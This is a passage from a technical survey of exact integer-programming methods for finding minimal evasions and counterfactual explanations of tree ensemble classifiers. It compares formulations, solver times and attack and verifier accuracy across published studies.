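Mišić then applied both methods to 15 drug design datasets, where the goal was to find the molecule with the highest predicted activity. Each forest had 100 trees, up to 1.3 million leaves, and between 4,306 and 9,491 features. Split generation solved 13 of the 15 problems to optimality within two hours, 10 of them within one hour. According to the times in his results table, Benders decomposition finished only three. A local search with ten random starts fell 5% to 26% short of the best solution from split generation.

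Some of these forests have far more leaves than the HIGGS model that took Chen and colleagues more than an hour per example. But they have only about two to four thresholds per feature, while the HIGGS model can have about 2,700. This fits the earlier evidence that thresholds per feature matter more than the number of features, although the two problems also have different objectives.

A simpler way to shrink the program is to leave out all split inequalities below a certain depth. The solver can then choose freely among the leaves below that depth, so the result is an upper bound on the highest prediction. For evasion, this would give a lower bound on r*. In Mišić's tests with 100 trees, keeping 15 of up to 26 levels for red wine and nine of 24 for concrete was enough to find an essentially optimal input.

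### Exact descriptions of a single tree

Operations researchers call a formulation ideal if every corner of its relaxation has whole-number values for the 0/1 variables. A linear objective always has an optimum at a corner, so an ideal program needs no branching. *Tightness of prescriptive tree-based mixed-integer optimization formulations* (Biggs and Perakis, 2023; also listed as *Tight Mixed-Integer Optimization Formulations for Prescriptive Trees*) shows that Mišić's program is not ideal even for one tree. Its example is a tree that tests the same feature twice, as the toy tree does.

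They propose two ways to repair it:

- The "expset" constraints use the ordering of the thresholds. If a feature lies below one threshold, it lies below all higher ones, so the constraint can switch off the leaves on the far side of those splits too.
- The "elbow" constraints apply where a path tests a feature twice in opposite directions. A leaf that requires x₀ < 2 but not x₀ < 1 can be active only to the extent that the two threshold variables differ, so l₂ ≤ p₀ − p₁.

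In the toy tree, both reduce to p₁ ≤ l₁, but in larger trees they can exclude different fractional solutions. Expset constraints also connect splits in separate branches, while elbow constraints can be stronger when the path has splits on other features in between. Biggs and Perakis prove that the expset program is ideal for any number of trees if the ensemble has only one feature.

They also propose a different program based on leaf boxes, with a variable for each feature value and one for each leaf. For a feature x and leaves with boxes from b to u, the constraints are

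Σ b_l·l ≤ x ≤ Σ u_l·l,

with the sums running over all the leaves of the tree, plus the condition that the leaf variables add up to 1. If one leaf is active, the feature has to lie within that leaf's box. With d features, this takes only 2d + 1 constraints per tree, and Biggs and Perakis prove that the program is ideal for a single tree.

They tested the leaf-box program on random forests trained on simulated data, again maximizing the prediction. The data had one to five features, and the trees averaged 2,893 leaves. With eight trees, the leaf-box program took 8.5 seconds on average and Mišić's took 49. With 32 trees, 32% of runs with the leaf-box program and 76% with Mišić's exceeded the 30-minute limit. With 32 trees and five features, the leaf-box program has 352 constraints and Mišić's has about 283,000. On real data with more features, though, Mišić's program could be faster.

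A tighter relaxation does not guarantee a faster solution. The expset constraints improved the relaxed bounds more than the elbow constraints did, but they made solving significantly slower, so Biggs and Perakis left them out of the main timing comparison. They suspect that the long constraints caused the slowdown.

For evasion, the leaf-box program has another weakness. It computes the distance from the feature values, and these can lie between the boxes of two half-active leaves. Suppose both toy features range from 0 to 10 and the original input is (5, 3), which scores +2. The minimal evasion lowers x₁ to 1, at a cost of 2. But with l₃ = 2/3 and l₄ = 1/3, the relaxed score is 0 and x₁ may lie anywhere from 1/3 to 4. It can therefore stay at 3, and the relaxed cost is 0. A program with threshold variables has to pay for the two thirds of the test that changed. The relaxed minima under L1,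 without guard values, are:

| Program | From (0, 3) | From (5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 encoding | 4/7 | 4/3 |
| 2016 encoding with p₁ ≤ l₁ | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Leaf boxes | 2/3 | 0 |
| True minimum | 1 | 2 |

The proof that the leaf-box program is ideal applies to linear objectives in its own variables. The distance to a given point is not linear in the feature values, so the proof does not cover it.

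### What can be proved for several trees

Combining ideal descriptions of single trees does not give an ideal description of an ensemble. Biggs and Perakis show this with two trees on one feature w between 0 and 3. The first tree outputs 1 up to w = 1 and 4 above it, and the second outputs 2 up to w = 2 and 3 above it. At w = 1, the relaxation of the leaf-box program allows full weight on the upper leaf of the first tree and a weight of one half on each leaf of the second. The average of the two outputs is then 3.25, which is above the real average of 1.5 at w = 1 and above what any mixture of real inputs averaging w = 1 can reach.

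In *A Reciprocity Between Tree Ensemble Optimization and Multilinear Optimization*, Kim, Richard and Tawarmalani (2025) write each leaf variable as a product with one factor per tested feature, since an input reaches a leaf if each feature lies in one of the intervals that the leaf allows. In the toy tree, let u = 1 if x₀ ≥ 2 and v = 1 if x₁ < 1. Then l₃ = uv and l₄ = u(1 − v). Such expressions are multilinear, meaning they are linear in each feature's variables when the others are fixed.

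Kim and colleagues show how to convert a tree ensemble problem into a multilinear one, and back, without increasing its size too much, so results about either problem can help with the other. Kim's doctoral thesis, *Discrete Optimization Models and Techniques for Problems in Data-Driven Prescriptive Analytics* (2022), includes this work and uses the connection to derive an exact, polynomial-size description of a single tree. It also gives conditions under which describing the parts of a larger problem separately yields an exact description of the whole.

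We are unlikely to find such a description for every ensemble. Maximizing an ensemble's prediction is NP-hard, as Mišić proves, but linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. If we could quickly write down a small ideal program for every ensemble, P would equal NP.

The new formulation by Kim and colleagues also had a practical advantage in tests, but those tests used transportation problems in which tree ensembles give the costs. Neither these tests nor those by Mišić and by Biggs and Perakis measured how long it takes to find a minimal evasion.

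Their results are most likely to carry over to the yes-or-no question that Andriushchenko and Hein asked, at least under L∞. That question is whether r* is at most ε, and the solver can answer it by maximizing the prediction within distance ε. If even the relaxed maximum is too low to flip the class, the relaxation alone proves that r* is larger than ε. Biggs and Perakis mention robustness checks as a use for tight bounds but did not run any.

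### OCEAN: a program for counterfactual explanations

Parmentier and Vidal presented OCEAN, short for Optimal Counterfactual Explanations, at ICML in 2021. Unlike the other programs of this period, it minimizes the change to a given input. It has very short constraints and far fewer 0/1 variables than the earlier encodings.

OCEAN treats an input's path through a tree as a flow. Each node has a continuous variable between 0 and 1. The flow is 1 at the root, and the flow at an internal node is the sum of the flows into its two children. For each depth d of each tree, a single 0/1 variable λ_d decides whether the input goes left or right:

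- the total flow from depth d into left children is at most λ_d;
- the total flow from depth d into right children is at most 1 − λ_d.

One variable per depth is enough because an input passes through only one node at each depth. The value of λ at the root sends the whole flow to one child, the next λ sends it to one of that child's children, and so on until it reaches a single leaf. Whole-number values for λ therefore force all the flows to be whole numbers. A full tree of depth 5 has 31 tests but needs only five of these variables. A forest of 100 such trees needs 500, compared with up to 3,100 threshold variables in the 2016 encoding.

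The savings come with two drawbacks. Setting λ to 1 below the root sends the input left at that depth but does not determine which test it passes, whereas fixing a threshold variable settles a test in every tree that contains that test. The λ variables also do not tighten the relaxation, since each can equal the fraction of the flow that goes left.

The flows alone would allow paths in different trees that require conflicting values of the same feature. To prevent this, OCEAN divides each numerical feature's range at its thresholds and gives each segment a continuous variable μ, the fraction of the segment that lies below the feature's value. The segments fill from the bottom up, so no μ may be larger than the one before it. The feature's value is the bottom of its range plus the sum of each segment's length times its μ.

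Suppose x₀ in the toy tree ranges from 0 to 10. Its segments run from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 10, so

x₀ = μ₀ + μ₁ + 8μ₂.

OCEAN sends values equal to a threshold to the left. An input that goes left at the threshold 2 must have μ₂ = 0. If it then goes right at the threshold 1, it must have μ₀ = 1 and μ₁ ≥ ε, where ε is a guard value, so the feature's value lies between 1 + ε and 2. (Unlike in this example, Parmentier and Vidal scale all features to lie between 0 and 1.) A binary feature needs only one variable. A categorical feature has one variable per category, and exactly one of these equals 1.

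OCEAN writes the L1 distance as a weighted sum of the μ variables and adds the original value as an extra boundary between segments. The weights can differ between features and between increases and decreases. For L0, OCEAN adds 0/1 variables that record whether a feature has changed. The L2 version has a quadratic objective because OCEAN works with actual feature values instead of precomputed interval costs. However, using actual values also lets users directly add linear relations between features, such as requiring a yearly repayment to equal twelve monthly ones.

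On the toy tree, OCEAN's relaxation under L1 has the same minima as the 2016 encoding, 4/7 from (0, 3) and 4/3 from (5, 3). On the two-tree model from the introduction, both give 30/7, while the interval program of Cui and colleagues gives 2.73.

Parmentier and Vidal state that OCEAN's relaxation is always at least as tight as that of Cui and colleagues, but the printed constraints do not guarantee this when two trees share a threshold. For example, two stumps might both split a feature at 5 when its original value is 2. The first outputs +1 on the left and −3 on the right, and the second outputs −3 on the left and +1 on the right. The total is −2 everywhere, so no evasion exists, and the relaxation of the interval program already has no solution. In OCEAN's relaxation, almost all the flow in the first stump can go left while half the flow in the second goes right, because only the tiny guard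 value links the two. The relaxed score reaches 0 at an L1 distance of about 1.5, so the solver has to branch to prove that no solution exists.

### How fast OCEAN was in 2021

Parmentier and Vidal compared OCEAN with their reimplementation of the interval program by Cui and colleagues. For random forests of 100 trees with depth at most 5, the average times over 20 inputs under L1 were:

| Dataset | Numerical features, of total | Interval program | OCEAN |
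|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 2 of 5 | 0.38 s | 0.52 s |
| Phishing | 8 of 30 | 0.94 s | 0.52 s |
| German Credit | 5 of 9 | 5.08 s | 1.16 s |
| Credit Card Default | 11 of 14 | 5.52 s | 1.34 s |
| Adult | 5 of 11 | 28.4 s | 1.22 s |
| Students Performance | 13 of 30 | 69.6 s | 1.10 s |
| Online News | 43 of 47 | over 900 s | 2.97 s |
| Spambase | 57 of 57 | over 900 s | 2.73 s |

OCEAN was more than 300 times faster on the last two datasets. But it was slower on COMPAS, and with trees of depth 8 it took 8.7 seconds on Phishing, compared with 2.2 for the interval program. The paper's claim of a speedup by orders of magnitude therefore holds for only some of the datasets.

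Parmentier and Vidal attribute part of the speedup to shorter constraints. OCEAN links each test only to the segments on either side of its threshold, while the interval program links it to every interval that passes the test. For Adult, the interval program had 163,605 non-zero coefficients and OCEAN had 18,330. At depth 8, the counts were about 3.2 million and 128,000. Parmentier and Vidal did not test how much of the speedup came from shorter constraints and how much from having fewer 0/1 variables.

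OCEAN's solving time still rose quickly with the number and depth of the trees. On the Online News dataset, it went from 0.07 seconds for 10 trees to 47 seconds for 500, and from 0.22 seconds at depth 3 to 73 seconds at depth 8. All average times stayed below two minutes.

The paper does not compare OCEAN with the 2016 encoding, which also avoids the long constraints of the interval program. The tests therefore do not show which is faster at finding the smallest evasion.

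### Keeping explanations plausible

The closest input with the desired prediction may rarely occur in practice. A forest's predictions tend to be arbitrary in regions with little training data, and a solver that minimizes distance will return a point from such a region if it is nearby. A rejected applicant might then get advice based on a combination of income, age and debt that no successful applicant has.

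Parmentier and Vidal prevent this with an isolation forest, a set of trees that split the data at random until each point is separated from the others. Unusual points tend to be alone after only a few splits, so their paths are short. Since an isolation forest consists of trees, OCEAN can include it with the same flow constraints. Another constraint requires the average depth of the leaves that the new input reaches to be at least δ. In their tests, Parmentier and Vidal trained the isolation forest on examples of the desired class and chose δ so that 10% of the training data counted as outliers.

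Without this constraint, all the explanations for Online News and Spambase were plausible by the same criterion, but only 25% of those for German Credit and none of those for Credit Card Default were. The constraint guarantees that every explanation meets the criterion, but it raised the average cost on German Credit from 0.09 to 1.13. It also roughly doubled the overall solving time, because the program now contains two forests. In tests from 2026 by Khouna and colleagues, the constraint made OCEAN 1.7 to 5.3 times slower.

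*Don't Explain Noise* (2022) adapts the constraint so that the share of data counted as outliers can vary. A stricter limit can increase the distance to the closest acceptable explanation but cannot reduce it.

### When a counterfactual is also a minimal evasion

For a model with two classes, a counterfactual program and an evasion program are the same if they use the same distance and allow the same inputs. With more classes, they differ even without extra constraints. A counterfactual explanation usually targets a particular class, which must outscore all the others. An evasion can end in any class but the original, so r* is again the smallest result over all the other classes.

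Adding a constraint can only raise the minimum. Parmentier and Vidal, for example, never let a person's age decrease and keep their sex fixed wherever a dataset includes these features. The explanation they find still changes the model's prediction, so its distance is an upper bound on r*. But the solver's lower bound applies only to inputs that satisfy the constraints, and a closer evasion may violate them. On German Credit, the average distance with the plausibility constraint was about twelve times the average without it. Using the larger figure to measure robustness would greatly overestimate how much change the model can withstand.

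r* is a lower bound on the distance to any constrained explanation, provided both use the same distance measure. If an applicant could not manage a change of size r*, no realistic advice based on that model will help.

The constraints also belong in the evasion program if they limit the attacker. A spammer cannot change the age of a domain name, and a fraudster may have to get past an outlier detector as well as the classifier. If that detector is an isolation forest, OCEAN's plausibility constraint is exactly the condition for getting past it, and the program's optimum is the smallest change that evades both models.

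## 2019 to 2024: the exact optimum as a yardstick for faster methods

An exact solution that takes an hour is too slow for most purposes, but it can show how good the faster methods are. An attack looks for an evading instance, and the distance of the one it finds is an upper bound on r*. A verifier proves that no evading instance exists within some distance, which gives a lower bound. If the two bounds are far apart, either could be loose, and r* is needed to tell which.

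Two ratios measure the errors:

- The attack ratio is the attack's distance divided by r*. It is at least 1.
- The verifier ratio is the verifier's bound divided by r*. It is at most 1.

On the webspam model of Chen and colleagues, an attack found evading instances at an average L∞ distance of 0.027, while their verifier proved an average lower bound of 0.0005, a factor of 54 smaller. Comparing both with the exact average of 0.00076 shows that nearly all of the gap comes from the attack, since its average distance is about 36 times the exact value and the verifier's bound is 0.66 times the exact value.

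### An attack and a verifier from 2019

The attack in that comparison is a black-box method by Minhao Cheng and others, which sees only the predicted class and therefore works on any classifier. These are the ratios for the tasks on which Chen and colleagues did not have to cut the exact runs to 50 examples:

| Task | Attack ratio, normal training | Attack ratio, robust training | Verifier ratio, normal training | Verifier ratio, robust training |
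|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| diabetes | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| ijcnn1 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| webspam | 36 | 3.2 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

For covtype, HIGGS, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the verifier ratios range from 0.79 to 1.00 with normal training and from 0.70 to 0.96 with robust training.

The attack overestimates the smallest evasion distance more for the normal models, which makes them look much stronger than they are and understates the benefit of robust training. Measured by the attack, robust training made the webspam model 1.8 times as hard to evade, but the factor is 20 when calculated from the exact distances. For the 2s and 6s, the factor is 2.6 using the attack and 5.5 using the exact distances.

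The verifier simplifies the search through the graph of leaf boxes. It takes the best value in each tree among the leaves within distance ε and adds these values without checking that the leaves overlap. If the total does not flip the class, no evasion exists within ε. But the total can be too high. The two stumps from the OCEAN example always score −2 together, yet each has a leaf worth +1, on opposite sides of the threshold at 5. If the feature starts at 2, both leaves are within reach once ε reaches 3. The total is then +2, so the verifier cannot rule out an evasion beyond that distance.

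To reduce such errors, the verifier first merges trees as in the exact clique method, but only in small groups. Merging the two stumps leaves only combinations worth −2. Larger groups give tighter bounds but take longer. On the robustly trained HIGGS model, 75 groups of four trees gave a bound of 0.75 times the optimum in 1.4 seconds, while the exact program took 59 minutes.

Chen and colleagues also tried a refinement that checks whether the choices in neighboring groups overlap. It raised the verifier ratio from 0.81 to 0.88 for the normal model of 2s and 6s. For HIGGS the ratio rose only from 0.79 to 0.82, and the computation took 17 times as long.

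For the normal ijcnn1 model, the published speedup of 4.6 over the exact program doesn't match the paper's own times of 4.64 seconds for the exact program and 0.101 seconds for the verifier, which give about 46. Either the speedup is too low by a factor of ten or the verifier's time should be 1.01 seconds.

### Moving from leaf to leaf

Zhang and colleagues designed an attack for tree ensembles that comes much closer to the optimum. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, and they call this list of leaves a leaf tuple. The attack starts from the tuple of an input that already evades the model. At each step, it considers the tuples that differ from the current one in a single tree, keeps those that some input can reach and that still evade the model, and moves to the one closest to the original input. It stops when none is closer than the current tuple.

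In the two-tree model from the introduction, the attack's result depends on its starting point. The original input is (2, 3), and the closest evasion under L2 is (5, 7), at distance 5. From (8, 7), at distance 7.2, the attack only has to change the second tree's leaf to reach (5, 7). From (8, 3), at distance 6, it would have to change both trees' leaves at once. Changing only the first leads to (8, 7), which is farther away, and changing only the second gives an input that no longer evades, so the attack stops at (8, 3) with an attack ratio of 1.2.

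Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from 20 random points and making small random jumps when the search gets stuck. On MNIST under L2, the jumps lowered the attack ratio, measured against the exact optimum, from 2.5 to 1.7.

A simpler attack that moves one feature at a time, without the jumps, had a ratio of 5.3 on the same task. A more thorough one, which tries to move the input into every other leaf of every tree, reached 1.9 but took 23 times as long as the leaf-tuple attack. The leaf-tuple attack is fast because it can ignore most trees. Only a tree whose leaf box has an edge at the current point can prevent the input from moving closer. For the MNIST model, which has 400 trees for the two classes involved, one step examined about 368 tuples on average.

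The tests used the boosted models of Chen and colleagues. With normal training, the ratios and the speedups over the exact program were:

| Task | Attack ratio, L1 | Attack ratio, L2 | Attack ratio, L∞ | Speedup, L1 | Speedup, L2 | Speedup, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 6 | 11 | 13 |
| diabetes | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 27 | 18 | 42 |
| ijcnn1 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 410 | 218 | 943 |
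| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.49 | 11 | 11 | 129 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.44 | 1.49 | 2.15 | 147 | 123 | 2,473 |
| MNIST | 1.65 | 1.67 | 2.07 | 213 | 134 | 1,582 |

On webspam, covtype and HIGGS, the ratios were between 1.10 and 1.50 under L1 and between 1.00 and 1.25 under L∞. The largest speedup was a factor of about 87,000, for HIGGS under L∞, where the attack took 0.036 seconds and the exact program took 52 minutes.

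The speedups are smaller under L1 and L2 mainly because the exact program is faster under those norms. For MNIST it took 375 seconds under L∞, 57 under L1 and 33 under L2. Under L∞, once one feature has moved by some amount, all the others can move just as far without increasing the distance, which probably makes it harder for the solver to discard branches.

The attack did worst on images. Again the exact solutions offer an explanation, since they show in which trees the attack ended up in a different leaf. For the 2s and 6s, without the random jumps, the median difference was 172 of 1,000 trees. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reaching the optimum through steady improvements would typically have required changing 36 trees in a single step. For ijcnn1, the median difference was three trees, and two at a time would have been enough. (These counts can exaggerate the problem, because several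 leaf tuples may be equally close to the original.)

Other attacks were further off. On MNIST under L∞, two black-box attacks had ratios of about 14 and 8. Cube, a random search by Andriushchenko and Hein that moves a few features at a time to the edge of the allowed range, had a ratio of 4. On breast-cancer, Cube did worse than both black-box attacks, with a ratio of 2.4 while theirs were below 1.2, so a ranking of attacks from one dataset may not hold on another.

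Random forests were easier for both methods. Across 100 test examples per task, the leaf-tuple attack had ratios of at most 1.07 under L2 and 1.17 under L∞. But the exact program took no more than 72 seconds on average for any of these forests. On the forest for 2s and 6s under L2, the exact program took 0.071 seconds and the attack took 0.045, so there was little reason to use an approximation.

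The exact computation can also be faster when the model has a special form. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 integer program by Fuyong Zhang and others for ensembles in which every feature and every tree's output takes one of two values, and say it is about four times as fast as the program by Kantchelian and colleagues. Each binary feature has only one threshold variable, so the program needs no ordering constraints. The speedup is much smaller than the attack's, but the program still computes r*.

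### Judging robust training

Researchers can also use exact evasion to compare models. Yizheng Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) used it in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* to test a new training method. (Hongge Chen, who led the work on the verifier, is a different researcher.) When the training algorithm considers a split, it assumes that an attacker moves the training points near the threshold to whichever side makes the split worse. It then picks the split with the best result under this assumption.

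They measured the average r* under L∞ on 100 test examples per task, or 5,000 for cod-rna, and compared the method with normal training and with an earlier robust method by Hongge Chen and others. The results for boosted trees were:

| Task | r*, normal | r*, earlier robust method | r*, new method | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.219 | 0.329 | 0.441 | 97.8% | 99.3% |
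| cod-rna | 0.034 | 0.056 | 0.066 | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| ijcnn1 | 0.027 | 0.033 | 0.046 | 97.9% | 93.7% |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.061 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 99.3% | 98.6% |

Because the distances are exact, a weak attack cannot explain why the new models look better. Yizheng Chen and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.78 times over normal training, but this mean of four ratios includes 5.45 for the digit dataset, and the other three average 1.89. For random forests, they report an average improvement of 1.7 times over the earlier robust method, but the four ratios in their table average 1.48.

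A large r* can also be a sign of a useless model, because a classifier that always predicts the same class has no evading instances. The random forest trained against L∞ changes on ijcnn1 came close to this. Its average r* was 3.9 times that of the normal forest, but its accuracy was only 92% on a test set where always predicting the most common class would score 90.5%. The area under its ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, was only 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Yizheng Chen and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of training against L∞ changes.

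Their main application was detecting spam links on Twitter. They rated how hard it is for a spammer to raise and to lower each of 25 features. For example, spreading a landing page over more IP addresses takes more servers from hosting companies that tolerate abuse, while adding hashtags costs almost nothing. The exact program then minimized the total cost of the changes instead of a plain distance, with weights of 1, 2 and 4 for negligible, low and medium costs and an infinite weight for high costs. The interval costs of the 2016 encoding allow such weights.

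By this measure, the best model was 10.6 times as hard to evade as a normally trained one, with average costs of 0.106 and 0.010. But the normal model had 30 trees of depth up to 8, and the robust one had 150 trees of depth up to 24, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of size. Two models of the larger size, trained with the earlier method against L∞ changes, were even harder to evade, with average costs of 0.133 and 0.156, but their accuracies were lower, at 94.5% and 91.9% compared with 96.5%.

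It is fairer to compare two models of the same size. One cost-aware model had an evasion cost of 0.104, an accuracy of 97.8% and a false positive rate of 2.7%. A model trained with the earlier method had an evasion cost of 0.080, an accuracy of 96.6% and a false positive rate of 5.5%. Training with the spammer's costs therefore improved both robustness and accuracy, though the evasion cost rose by 30%, much less than a factor of ten.

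The exact program was still too slow for retraining on evading instances, as it had been in 2015. Yizheng Chen and colleagues note that a single solution can take up to an hour. At an hour each, one pass over the 295,870 Twitter training examples would take a single machine 34 years. The exact program remained practical for testing, which needs only a few hundred solutions per model.

### Veritas and repeated evasion

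Veritas, which Devos, Meert and Davis published in 2021, searches the same graph of leaf boxes as the 2019 verifier, but it can also return an evading instance. It builds a combination of overlapping leaves one at a time, using a heuristic to choose the next leaf. In its usual form, it looks for the input within a user-set maximum distance δ that the model misclassifies most confidently, rather than for the closest evasion.

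Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, ran Veritas and the 2016 program on ten datasets, with 10,000 test examples each and changes measured under L∞. For boosted trees, the total times for some of them were:

| Dataset | Integer program | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| covtype | 7.7 min | 6.4 s |
| MNIST | 20 min | 1.1 min |
| webspam | 23.7 min | 25.8 s |
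| vehicle | 2.4 h | 12 min |
| HIGGS | 3.7 h | 1.4 min |

Across all ten, Veritas was between 12 and 159 times faster, but it only had to search within a fixed distance, while the integer program minimized the distance. Andriushchenko and Hein had made the integer program about a hundred times faster by fixing the distance, so this difference may account for much of Veritas's lead.

Cascioli and colleagues wanted to speed up both methods when a user attacks the same model thousands of times. They noticed that most evasions of a given model change the same few features. On MNIST and webspam, fewer than 10% of the features appeared in more than 5% of the evasions. Their method therefore works in two stages:

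1. It attacks up to 500 examples, in batches of 100, and counts how often each feature changes. From these counts it selects the most frequently changed 5% of features, and enlarges the set to as much as 40% if too many attacks fail.
2. For each remaining example, it freezes all other features at their original values and removes the branches that the input can then no longer reach. It runs the attack on these smaller trees.

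Any evasion of the smaller trees also evades the full model, because the frozen features have the same values in both. But when the smaller search fails, an evasion may still exist that requires changing a frozen feature. On average, the smaller search missed such an evasion in 6.4% of cases. A "mixed" version avoids these errors by running the full search whenever the smaller one fails or exceeds a short time limit.

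The mixed version always finds an evasion if the full search can, but that evasion may be farther away than r*. Suppose the method freezes x₂ at 3 in the two-tree model. The only evasion left is (8, 3), at an L∞ distance of 6, while (5, 7) is at distance 4. With δ = 7, the smaller search succeeds and the method returns (8, 3). Taking its distance as r* would overestimate robustness by 50%. With δ = 5, the smaller search fails, and the full search then finds (5, 7). The method correctly reports an evasion within δ in both cases, but the distance equals r* only in the second.

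Cascioli and colleagues report that the mixed version sped up the integer program by a factor of 1.6 to 7.1. That range matches their table only without six random forests on which the full search hit a six-hour limit before attempting all 10,000 examples. For four of those six, the table lists speedups between 1.0 and 1.4. By this measure, the mixed version helped least on the difficult models, where users most need the speedup.

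In the same tests, random forests were much harder for the exact program than boosted trees, which complicates the finding that forests are easy for it. The program ran out of time on some forests after six hours for 10,000 examples, so it needed more than about 2.2 seconds per example on average for those forests, compared with 1.3 seconds for the slowest boosted model. Larger trees may well explain why the two studies differ, because Cascioli and colleagues tuned the size of each model separately, whereas Zhang and colleagues limited their forests to a depth of 8.

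### Errors in the comparison itself

The published ratios can mislead even when r* is exact for each input, because exact solutions take a lot of computation and researchers often compute them for fewer examples. Chen et al. and Zhang et al. averaged the faster methods' results over 500 examples but some of the exact results over only 50. If the standard deviation of r* across inputs is about equal to its mean, the standard error of the mean is 14% of the mean for 50 examples and 4.5% for 500.

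Differences of this size do appear. The average r* for the same HIGGS model is 0.0028 in the first paper and 0.004 in the second. For MNIST, the averages are 0.011 and 0.014. Both papers list an average lower bound of 0.011 for MNIST, so the verifier ratio is 1.00 with one sample and 0.79 with the other, and the 1.00 may be due to chance.

Sampling does not explain the mismatches on breast-cancer and diabetes, whose test sets contain only 137 and 154 examples, fewer than the 500 in the usual sample. Two exact computations for the same model over the whole test set should agree, but the two papers report 0.210 and 0.222 for breast-cancer, and 0.049 and 0.056 for diabetes. They may have averaged over different examples, for instance by differing in how they treat inputs that the model already misclassifies. The reference values differ by up to 14%, which is more than the leaf-tuple attack's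 reported error on these two tasks.

Rounding matters for very small distances. The attack ratio of 1.00 for HIGGS is 0.004 divided by 0.004. Both distances are rounded to one significant digit, so the true ratio could be as high as 1.29.

All the ratios for attacks and verifiers given above are also ratios of averages, which give most weight to inputs with a large r*. Suppose an attack finds 0.01 where r* is 0.001, and 0.1 where r* is 0.1. The ratio of the averages is 0.055/0.0505, or about 1.09, but the average of the ratios is 5.5. The ratio of averages barely reflects the tenfold error on the input where the model is most fragile. A few failures can also dominate the ratio of averages. The ratio of 36 on webspam could arise if the attack found the optimum for nine inputs out of ten and returned distances of about 0.26 for the rest. Distinguishing these situations requires the ratios for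 individual inputs.

Inputs on which the solver times out distort the results most, because they are unlikely to be typical. If solving time rises with r*, as it seemed to when robust training increased r* a lot, the missing inputs are the most robust ones.

Imagine a test with 100 inputs. For 80 of them, r* is 0.01, the attack finds 0.011 and the verifier proves 0.009. For the other 20, r* is 0.05, the attack finds 0.10 and the verifier proves 0.02. The solver finishes the 80 easy inputs. On each of the 20 hard ones it stops with an incumbent of 0.08 and a proven lower bound of 0.03. The results depend heavily on what the researcher does with these 20:

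| Treatment of the unfinished inputs | Average taken for r* | Attack ratio | Verifier ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values (unknown to the researcher) | 0.018 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| Left out of every average | 0.010 | 1.1 | 0.90 |
| Left out of the exact average only | 0.010 | 2.9 | 1.12 |
| Incumbents counted as optima | 0.024 | 1.2 | 0.47 |

Leaving the hard inputs out of every average makes both fast methods look nearly perfect and the model look much less robust than it is. Leaving them out of only the exact average makes the attack look worse than it is and gives a verifier ratio above 1, which is impossible for any single input. Counting incumbents as optima makes the attack look better than it is, the model look more robust, and the verifier look worse.

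The average r* is between 0.014, using the solver's lower bounds for the hard inputs, and 0.024, using its incumbents. So the attack ratio is between 1.2 and 2.1, and the verifier ratio is between 0.47 and 0.80.

Some statistics can be computed without the missing optima. The median r* is exactly 0.01, because the proven bounds put all 20 unfinished inputs above it. For an attacker who can change features by at most 0.02, 80 of the inputs are open to evasion and the other 20 are safe.

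## Solver settings and numerical precision

Solve time can vary widely for the same encoding and solver, depending largely on how the user prepares the program and which question they ask. The answer may vary too, because solvers and tree libraries both work with rounded numbers.

### Preparing the program

Kantchelian and colleagues use one threshold variable for all logically equivalent tests, even when their written forms differ. For example, the tests x₅ < 0 and −x₅ > 0 share one variable. This leaves the solver with fewer 0/1 variables to branch on.

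They also declare the leaf variables continuous so that the solver branches only on thresholds, but they give no timings to show how much this saves. A user could also guide the search with branching priorities, which Gurobi and other solvers accept for individual variables. Thresholds shared by many trees are good candidates for high priority. Neither Kantchelian and colleagues nor Khouna and colleagues mention using priorities, though, and simple rules can lengthen the search. In the one-tree example from 2016, branching on the root's test first takes five relaxations, while branching on the test below it takes three.

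A solver can begin its search with an incumbent found by a fast attack, which is called a warm start. Kantchelian and colleagues used one for the hardened model that their solver could not finish. If time runs out, the result is at least as good as the attack's. A warm start also lets the solver discard some branches earlier, but it may not make proving optimality much faster. In the packing example from the introduction, a solver that started with the best packing would still have to solve all five linear programs, because it needs their bounds to rule out anything better.

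The attack's distance, R, is also an upper bound on the distance to the minimal evasion, so leaf boxes farther than R from the original input cannot contain it. One can delete those leaves and fix the threshold variables that would require a larger move. Chen and colleagues remove leaves this way from their graph of leaf boxes, and the same step works for the integer program.

The HIGGS model can have about 2,700 thresholds per feature, and the leaf-tuple attack found evasions at an average L∞ distance of 0.004. If the thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 22 per feature would lie within that distance, and the program would keep about 600 of a possible 76,500 threshold variables. Solvers fix some of the others themselves once they have an incumbent, so the step probably saves less time than these counts suggest. Under L0 the size of a move doesn't matter, so the step removes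 only leaves that require changing too many features.

### Asking about one radius

Minimizing the distance gives r*, while a fixed-radius query checks only whether any evading instance exists within a distance ε. Cascioli and colleagues point out that the right choice depends on the purpose. The query is enough to find the share of test examples that withstand changes of a given size, but computing the average distance to the nearest evasion requires minimization. For hardening a model, any large set of evading instances will do, even if the search misses a few.

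Under L∞, fixing the variables of all thresholds farther than ε from the original values enforces the distance limit, so the program needs no distance term. The solver then only has to move the score towards the other class. Under L1 and L2, the program needs a constraint on the sum of the interval costs instead.

Fixing the radius gave Andriushchenko and Hein a hundredfold speedup on average, the largest measured gain from any of these choices. A minimizing run can also answer the query early, with yes once the incumbent's distance is at most ε or no once the lower bound exceeds ε.

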